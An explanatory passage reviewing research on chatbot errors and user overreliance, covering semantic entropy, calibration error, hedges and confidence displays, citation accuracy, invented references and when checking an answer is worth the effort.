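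In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks. For a pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

Semantic entropy doesn't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If many web pages wrongly place the conference in Geneva, a model trained on them may output "Geneva" ten times out of ten, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. The same limitation applies to moral advice. In Klem and Peters' test, chatbots usually responded to a given pair of disputing parties the same way in all three rounds, so low entropy would have made the chatbots' side-taking look dependable.

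### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

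Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accuracyₘ and confidenceₘ are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that bin. For example, take 100 answers in three bins:

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 5 points |

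The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third, and the formula counts both as errors.

A model that gets 72 of 100 answers right would have zero calibration error if it assigned 72% confidence to every answer, but those scores wouldn't show users which answers were right. Researchers therefore also test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

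Models have often done badly on both counts. In early 2025, Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, asked leading models to give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Every model tested had a calibration error above 70 percentage points, measured with a metric similar to ECE. The models got most of the questions wrong while claiming to be sure. Such a hard test exaggerates overconfidence, and companies have since released much stronger models.

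Chatbots more often express doubt in words than in numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) tested how well those words match a model's accuracy. For each question, a model wrote 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal, and people rated them to create a scale for hedges. Most of the models tested on this scale were unreliable, though careful instructions improved them. Scoring that rewards abstention might also help, because a model benefits from declining to answer only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

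### "I'm not sure, but..."

People respond strongly to words that express confidence or doubt. In the trivia experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants could use a model's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

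*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges help people reach the right answer. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers that were presented as coming from a fictional search assistant, though the researchers had taken them from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

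One group saw the AI answers without hedges. For the second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
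| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges went in the same direction but weren't significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges must therefore have worked by making people more careful. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was nearly the same on both, at about 76% and 74%, so the hedges may have made them somewhat more careful with unhedged answers too.

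The people without AI did best because the AI was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better system, we could predict how often they would be right from the last two rows of the table. People given unhedged answers would do better than people without AI once the system was right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 58%. If the system was right 90% of the time, people would be right 86% of the time with first-person hedges and 83% without hedges, compared with 77% with no AI. But users of such a system might soon learn to ignore a hedge that appeared on half of its answers.

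Hedges on individual answers also had a downside. In the impersonal group, they lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, though they raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. Their average rating on a five-point scale was 2.91, compared with 3.25 without hedges. This gives companies a reason to avoid such wording. Microsoft nonetheless uses it as an example in its design guidance. The guidance also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with a system's actual users.

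### What people take "confidence" to mean

A label or a percentage looks more precise than a hedge, but people disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot with confidence indicators. The participants all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood a figure such as 85% in several ways:

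- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer.

Several participants switched between meanings during the same interview. Someone who thinks 85% means the AI has checked the answer has little reason to check it again, while someone who reads it as a probability should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. Most participants preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained where they came from.

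Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. For health or medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. About 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Some 94.7% reported checking answers some of the time, more often by looking things up online or reviewing the chatbot's sources than by asking it for a confidence rating, which was one of the least common methods.

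In the experiment, 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass to find acceleration, when it should have divided. The screenshot had one of these indicators or none:

- a high- or low-confidence label, in small text or in a more prominent chat bubble
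- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, and participants rated the chatbot again.

Before the reveal, people rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. They rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62, which is still above the middle of the scale. Whether the indicator showed high or low confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, although both effects were small.

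The format of the indicator also mattered little. Initial trust was 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations higher with small text labels or source icons than with percentages, but neither labels nor icons were significantly better than no indicator. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences between formats disappeared. Trust then depended mostly on correctness and was 1.94 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

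The effect's disappearance is unsurprising, because a confidence label adds nothing once people know that an answer is wrong. Chatbot users often never find out, so they may act on their first impression. The stronger reason to doubt these indicators is that their effects were small to begin with. But participants had no decision to make, and may have paid the indicators less attention than they would have with something at stake.

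The reveal did show that overconfidence can harm a company. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be safer. They also say that indicators seemed less effective for medical answers, but in their analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of high or low confidence didn't differ significantly by topic.

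### Marking the doubtful parts

A single confidence score covers a whole answer, even if only one number in it is doubtful, but highlighting can direct users to that number. In the first experiment of *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 90 participants used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length. Those using the tool took about half as long per choice (1.6 minutes instead of 3.4) and were similarly accurate on routine comparisons. In the last comparison, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of down, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

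In the second experiment, 120 people used one of three versions of a language-model tool. One had no highlighting, one highlighted a measurement in red if its token probability was 50% or less, and one also highlighted the other measurements in green. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colors. Accuracy on the routine comparisons stayed high in every group, so the highlighting reduced overreliance without an obvious drawback.

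The experiment's conditions were close to ideal, however. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult comparison, so the red highlights tended to mark the errors, and a user who asked again got the right figure from the same tool. Even so, of 31 people who saw highlighting and put the whole comparison into their first query, only 15 asked a meaningful follow-up question. Outside an experiment, a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer or repeat it when asked again.

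Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty information at different levels of detail, under less favorable conditions. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got four of them right. Participants could open the links in its answers or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

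| Uncertainty shown for | Gave the same answer as the AI | Right | Opened links | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | no significant change | no significant change |

Shading individual words increased people's agreement with the AI, whether its answers were right or wrong. People checked answers less when they saw scores for reasoning steps, perhaps because the diagram felt like a check. One participant did not verify the answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. People's confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 with scores for the whole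 answer and 3.96 with scores for reasoning steps.

More detail is therefore not always better, but the study can't isolate the effect of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own statements, and each type of score had a different visual design. Villavicencio and colleagues also left overconfident scores uncorrected to reflect what current systems might show. If the shading misses a wrong claim, the unshaded text may reassure the reader. Better scores could produce a different result.

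### Rejecting right answers too

A display that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice, and one group read it unaltered. The others got one of three changes:

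- A disclaimer reminded them to verify the information.
- Highlighting marked words with a token probability below about 37% in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink.
- An implicit answer gave an argument or the steps of a calculation but left out the conclusion.

To measure reliance, Bo and colleagues used only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. They calculated the share of right advice that people followed and the share of wrong advice that they rejected, then combined the two:

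appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. These are the results for the logic questions:

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
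| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers led people to reject significantly more wrong advice. People also followed less of the right advice, but those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong, so extra caution looks better here than it would with a more accurate chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice that contradict people's first answers, 90 pieces are right, and people follow the advice at the rates in the table.

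| Form of the advice | Right advice followed, out of 90 | Wrong advice followed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59.4 | 5.6 |
| With disclaimer | 63.9 | 4.4 |
| With highlighting | 46.8 | 3.8 |
| Implicit answer | 52.2 | 3.7 |

Highlighting would stop people from following about two pieces of wrong advice, but also about 13 pieces of right advice. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a film recommendation.

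The trade-off is clearer in the jar task. When Bo and colleagues counted any shift toward the advice as reliance, implicit answers significantly raised the rejection of bad advice, from 15% to 43%, but also significantly cut the use of good advice, from 91% to 67%. Implicit answers left people to finish the calculation themselves, and some apparently didn't bother. Highlighting made people less likely to adopt good advice in full, and they rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful.

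The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task, and its success on the logic questions may be due to chance, since the study made 36 comparisons and about two would look significant by chance alone. Participants saw the disclaimer only a few times, while regular users may learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study of medical students, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail seems more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task.

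## Citing sources and checking answers

Confidence scores and warnings can make users doubt an answer, but users still need a way to check whether it is right. Links to sources offer one if the sources exist and support the answer, and if users open them.

### How a chatbot produces a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches documents before it answers, usually has five steps:

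1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search system ranks passages by how well they match each query. Many systems convert the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings.
3. The software adds the best passages to the model's input.
4. The model generates an answer token by token.
5. The model writes the citations as part of its text, or the software attaches the addresses of passages it retrieved.

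A common measure of how well a passage matches in step 2 is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and d is the embedding of the passage. A value near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

The process can go wrong in several ways:

- **The search finds the wrong document.** A passage can match the topic of a question without answering it. In their experiment on fact-checking, Yazan and colleagues used a question about which global investment firm had recently committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. No firm had. A search turns up pages that fit part of the question, such as investments by other kinds of company or in other years, and chatbots usually gave a wrong answer.
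- **The model misreads the right document.** It may report a forecast as a result, or apply a figure for one country to a whole continent.
- **The link doesn't support the sentence.** The model may write a sentence from its training, or from a different passage, and cite a page that is merely on the same subject.
- **The reference doesn't exist.** A model that writes web addresses itself can produce a plausible one that leads nowhere.

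Software can largely prevent invented references by linking only to pages it has retrieved. Anthropic's Citations API, a tool for developers, goes further and identifies the exact characters in the source document that a citation refers to. This makes checking faster, but the model can still misread the passage.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentences they accompany. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support that get it from their citations. Suppose a chatbot writes five sentences about a tram line:

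| Sentence | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 2019. | City press release | Yes |
| It is 12 kilometers long. | Encyclopedia article | Yes |
| It carries 40,000 passengers a day. | Newspaper article | No, the article gives 40,000 as a forecast |
| It cost 300 million euros. | None | No source |
| The city's bus company runs it. | Company website | Yes |

Three of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 75%. Three of the five sentences have support, so recall is 60%. If the chatbot dropped the newspaper link, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%, but the reader would be no better informed about passenger numbers. An answer with one good citation and four uncited claims would also have 100% precision, but only 20% recall.

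Neither measure shows that a sentence is true. If the encyclopedia gives the wrong length for the tram line, the citation still counts as good.

The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, uses a language model as the judge. A factual sentence that needs a citation and has none gets a recall score of zero. Transitions and summaries of claims already cited are exempt. For precision, the judge accepts a passage that supports some key points of the sentence. The newspaper article might pass by that standard because it contains the figure of 40,000.

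### How often citations fail with search switched on

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and had them write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program paired each claim with its citation and opened the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. These are some of the results:

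| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who opens a link to see whether it works will nearly always find a relevant page. The user has to look for the specific claim to notice when the page doesn't support it.

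The last column probably understates how often citations were good. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed a claim if it was unsure or could not find the facts on the page, so a failed claim isn't necessarily false. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions.

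More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many times a model could use its search tools, from two to 150. The share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models become less able to match facts to the pages they came from as the material accumulates. They tested this on only two models, but the result is a reason for caution about long reports with dozens of links.

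Invented links are less common than unsupported claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents with web search. It counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't open and 3% to 13% were invented.

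Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. Most of that difference came from the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%.

In a second test, on questions written by experts in 32 fields, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links failed to open, as did 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's rate reached 17.4% in medicine, where a dead link can leave a patient unable to check a claim. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links conservative, but a link to a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as invented.

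### A headline about ChatGPT's references

Older figures still circulate as if they described chatbots in general. In November 2025, the technology website Tech.co published Mallett (2025), *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*. The article reports on Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, who tested GPT-4o in June 2025. They asked it for six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations, and looked up all 176 references it produced:

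| Result | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 35 | 19.9% |
| Real, with at least one error | 64 | 36.4% |
| Real and fully correct | 77 | 43.8% |

The headline figure of "more than half" adds the first two rows together. GPT-4o invented about a fifth of its references, and the rest of that figure is real papers cited with mistakes, such as a wrong year or page number. The most common mistake was a wrong DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to a paper online. The article's list of key points also gives 141 as the number of references on which ChatGPT made errors, but that is the number of real references. The main text has the correct figures.

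GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied far less than depression. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern. Of the 33 invented references with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated paper, so a working link doesn't prove that the reference exists.

Linardon and colleagues used plain prompts, gave GPT-4o no retrieved documents and generated each review only once. OpenAI has since replaced that model. Their study is therefore a poor guide to how often a current chatbot with search invents a reference. The rate of invented references remains high when models compose the references themselves. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the models invented between 14% and 95% of them.

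A reader can usually find out with one search that a paper cited by a chatbot doesn't exist. If the paper is real, the reader has to read it to find out whether it supports the chatbot's claim.

### What sources and explanations do to reliance

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. 308 Americans each got eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

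| Theta's response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. When an answer had both an explanation and sources, most of this protection against errors disappeared.

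In the first row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible.

Sources alone look best in this experiment partly because Theta was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would be right more often with both sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. A company with an accurate chatbot therefore has a good reason to keep the explanations, even though they make the remaining errors more convincing.

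People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as 3 of the 12 wrong explanations did. For example, the wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, a share of about half. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so other features of those three questions may explain some of the difference.

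Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened links for all four of the answers that had them. Although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened one when Theta was wrong gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

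Links can also reassure people who don't read them. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links might increase trust without helping anyone find an error, but they did not test such links.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

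A link to a 15-page paper leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. PaperTrail, a research tool from the University of Minnesota and NASA, does that work in advance. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe how it works:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model breaks every paragraph of the source papers into separate claims. The software finds sentences in the same paper that may serve as evidence for each one.
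2. When a user asks a question, one model call produces the answer and another breaks the answer into claims.
3. The software selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with the claims in the answer.
4. The screen shows which relevant claims from the papers appear in the answer and which ones the answer leaves out. Users can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and its evidence.

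Showing what an answer omits is unusual. Ordinary citations can help a reader check what an answer contains, but they don't show when it has left out an important limitation.

In the user test, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words on missions to Mars. Each did one task with PaperTrail and another with a simpler tool that linked sentences to passages in the papers. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

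reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing that the measure counts.

| Measure | Simpler tool | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they kept about as much of its text as they did without it. Over half of the participants mentioned time pressure. They had a target of 20 minutes per task, and the tool took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said they relied on the AI more because time was short.

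The measure of reliance is crude, because someone who finds and corrects the one false number in a draft scores nearly 1, about the same as someone who accepts everything. The drafts also contained no planted errors, so the test can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find mistakes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from using the tools properly. The result still gives reason not to judge such tools by what people say about trust.

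### Verification buttons, warnings and forced pauses

Another approach is to put a check inside the chat itself. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or not very conversational. Participants also had one of four verification options:

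- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a verification button that they had to click before continuing
- a verification button that they could click if they wanted to.

The two styles and four options made eight groups of about 60 people each. Afterwards, participants rated how credible they found the chatbot and its information.

This experiment found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to a common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to think of the assistant this way.

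According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, not among those who only saw the warning icon. Those who clicked were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked.

People who choose to click may already be more doubtful, so comparing them with those who don't exaggerates the effect of the button. The required button avoids this problem, because everyone in that group had to click. However, the assistant gave only false information, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether people would trust a right answer more after checking it, or whether they would still click after the button had confirmed the first 50 answers.

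*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) found that ChatGPT's standard warning made no difference to medical students. The 186 participants read three cases that each fitted two diagnoses equally well. After choosing one, they read an argument for the other that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent version of the warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

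These students were already reluctant to follow the advice. They gave it about half the weight people typically give advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to reduce that weight. The study is therefore better evidence about wary future doctors than about people who readily believe chatbots. The estimate of the warning's effect is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning having halved or doubled the odds of a change.

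Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept advice. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, on decisions about nutrition. People had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion to appear, or click to request it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

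As with first-person hedges, companies have a commercial reason to avoid such designs. A pause also helps only if people can judge the answer, and waiting 30 seconds won't help someone who knows nothing about a drug interaction detect an error.

### Automated checks and second opinions

Software can do some of the checking before the user sees the answer. A typical system breaks the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to assess whether the evidence supports it. The chatbot can then correct or remove claims the evidence doesn't support.

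Checking whether a source exists is the easiest step to automate. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine. The models could replace bad links before finishing their answers.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

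The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, most worked. For GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of links were still broken because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

Academic references need a different check, since many have no link. Xu and colleagues built a program that searches for each title in scholarly databases and then on the web. It accepts a reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar, which allows a difference of about a word or two in a long title. In their test, 0.4% of references from real papers fell at or below that threshold, compared with 50.3% of model-generated references.

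The program checked 2.2 million references from papers at computer science conferences and flagged 2,530. A team of 16 people spent about a month reviewing the flagged references and confirmed that 739 of them (29%) were invalid. Automation saved a lot of work, but a journal that rejected papers because of the flags alone would have accused many honest authors. In a survey by the same researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, so even an imperfect program could catch errors that reviewers miss.

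These programs check only that a source exists. Detecting the more common failure, a real source that doesn't support the claim, requires a model to read the source and judge it. That model may misread the passage the same way as the model that wrote the answer. If a false claim has spread across the web, both models may also find the same false pages and treat them as confirmation.

Asking a second chatbot also does not reliably correct a wrong answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and a browser extension recorded which other sites they visited. People who consulted another AI tool, such as a different chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate overall. They were clearly more accurate when the first chatbot was right, but not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

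Ordinary web pages didn't help significantly either. This test was harsh, because the researchers picked questions that confuse chatbots and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Anyone who looked up the question was likely to find the same mistake. Participants were also no more likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

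Checking one model's answers against another's helps less when the models make the same errors. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question and both right on 81. Even if they give the same wrong answer to that one question, a user who accepts only answers on which they agree will be wrong about 1.2% of the time (1 in 82). Now suppose the second model repeats five of the first one's ten errors. The models then agree on 85 right answers and five wrong ones, so 5.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 10% for either model alone. Churilov's study of invented software packages showed that some overlap is realistic.

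Checking a chatbot's answer against different evidence is more valuable than only asking another model. A court database, a package registry or a drug label doesn't repeat a language model's mistakes, although someone still has to read it correctly.

Relying on an automated checker may also weaken people's own judgment. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real, with help from an AI system. They did 21% better on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The group was small, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

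### When a check is worth the effort

Nobody can check everything, and for many answers it would be a waste of time. A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

P(error) × P(check finds the error) × loss > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of answers to some kind of question are wrong, a careful check finds 80% of the errors, and the check takes time worth $5. If acting on a wrong answer would cost $500, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, so it is worth doing. If acting on a wrong answer would cost only $20, the check saves an average of $0.80 and isn't worth $5. The check breaks even when a wrong answer would cost $125, which is $5 / (0.05 × 0.8).

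It is easy to overestimate the chance of finding an error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time when the AI was wrong. At that rate, the break-even loss would rise from $125 to about $270. An error also counts as found only if the person acts on it, which Schwartz failed to do in *Mata v. Avianca*.

A weak check can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. If asking a second model takes 10 cents' worth of time and catches half of the errors, it is worth doing when an error would cost more than $4. For the $500 decision, the careful check is still better, saving an average of $15 after its cost, compared with $12.40 for the second model.

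The error rate also varies by subject. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references in its reviews on depression and 29% in those on body dysmorphic disorder. Looking up a reference by its title takes perhaps a minute and nearly always reveals whether the paper exists. If that minute is worth $1 and the search finds 95% of invented references, checking a reference on depression is worthwhile when citing an invented one would lose the user more than about $18. For body dysmorphic disorder, the threshold is under $4. A user who knows that obscure subjects are riskier can therefore save time on familiar ones.

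The rule leaves out the harm from false alarms. If 95% of answers are right, and a check leads someone to reject 2% of those at a cost of $100 each, false alarms add an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × $100 = $1.90 to the cost of checking an answer. With a medical answer, a false alarm could lead someone to refuse a treatment that works.

Designers can change several of the factors users weigh when deciding whether to check an answer. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that source links mainly reduce the effort of attempting a check, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail make the check more likely to succeed. No study has yet compared the two directly. A link to the exact passage should help somewhat in both ways, since it saves time and makes a mismatch between the answer and its source easier to see.

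The person who could check a chatbot's answer often bears only part of the loss if it is wrong. A made-up reference may embarrass an author for a few minutes, while hundreds of readers waste time looking for a paper that doesn't exist. A consultant who skips a $5 check on a figure in a client's report may save money even if the client stands to lose $500. Such checks are worth doing when everyone's losses are counted, but they are likely to happen only if an employer, a court or a journal requires them.

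## Making moral advice safer to use

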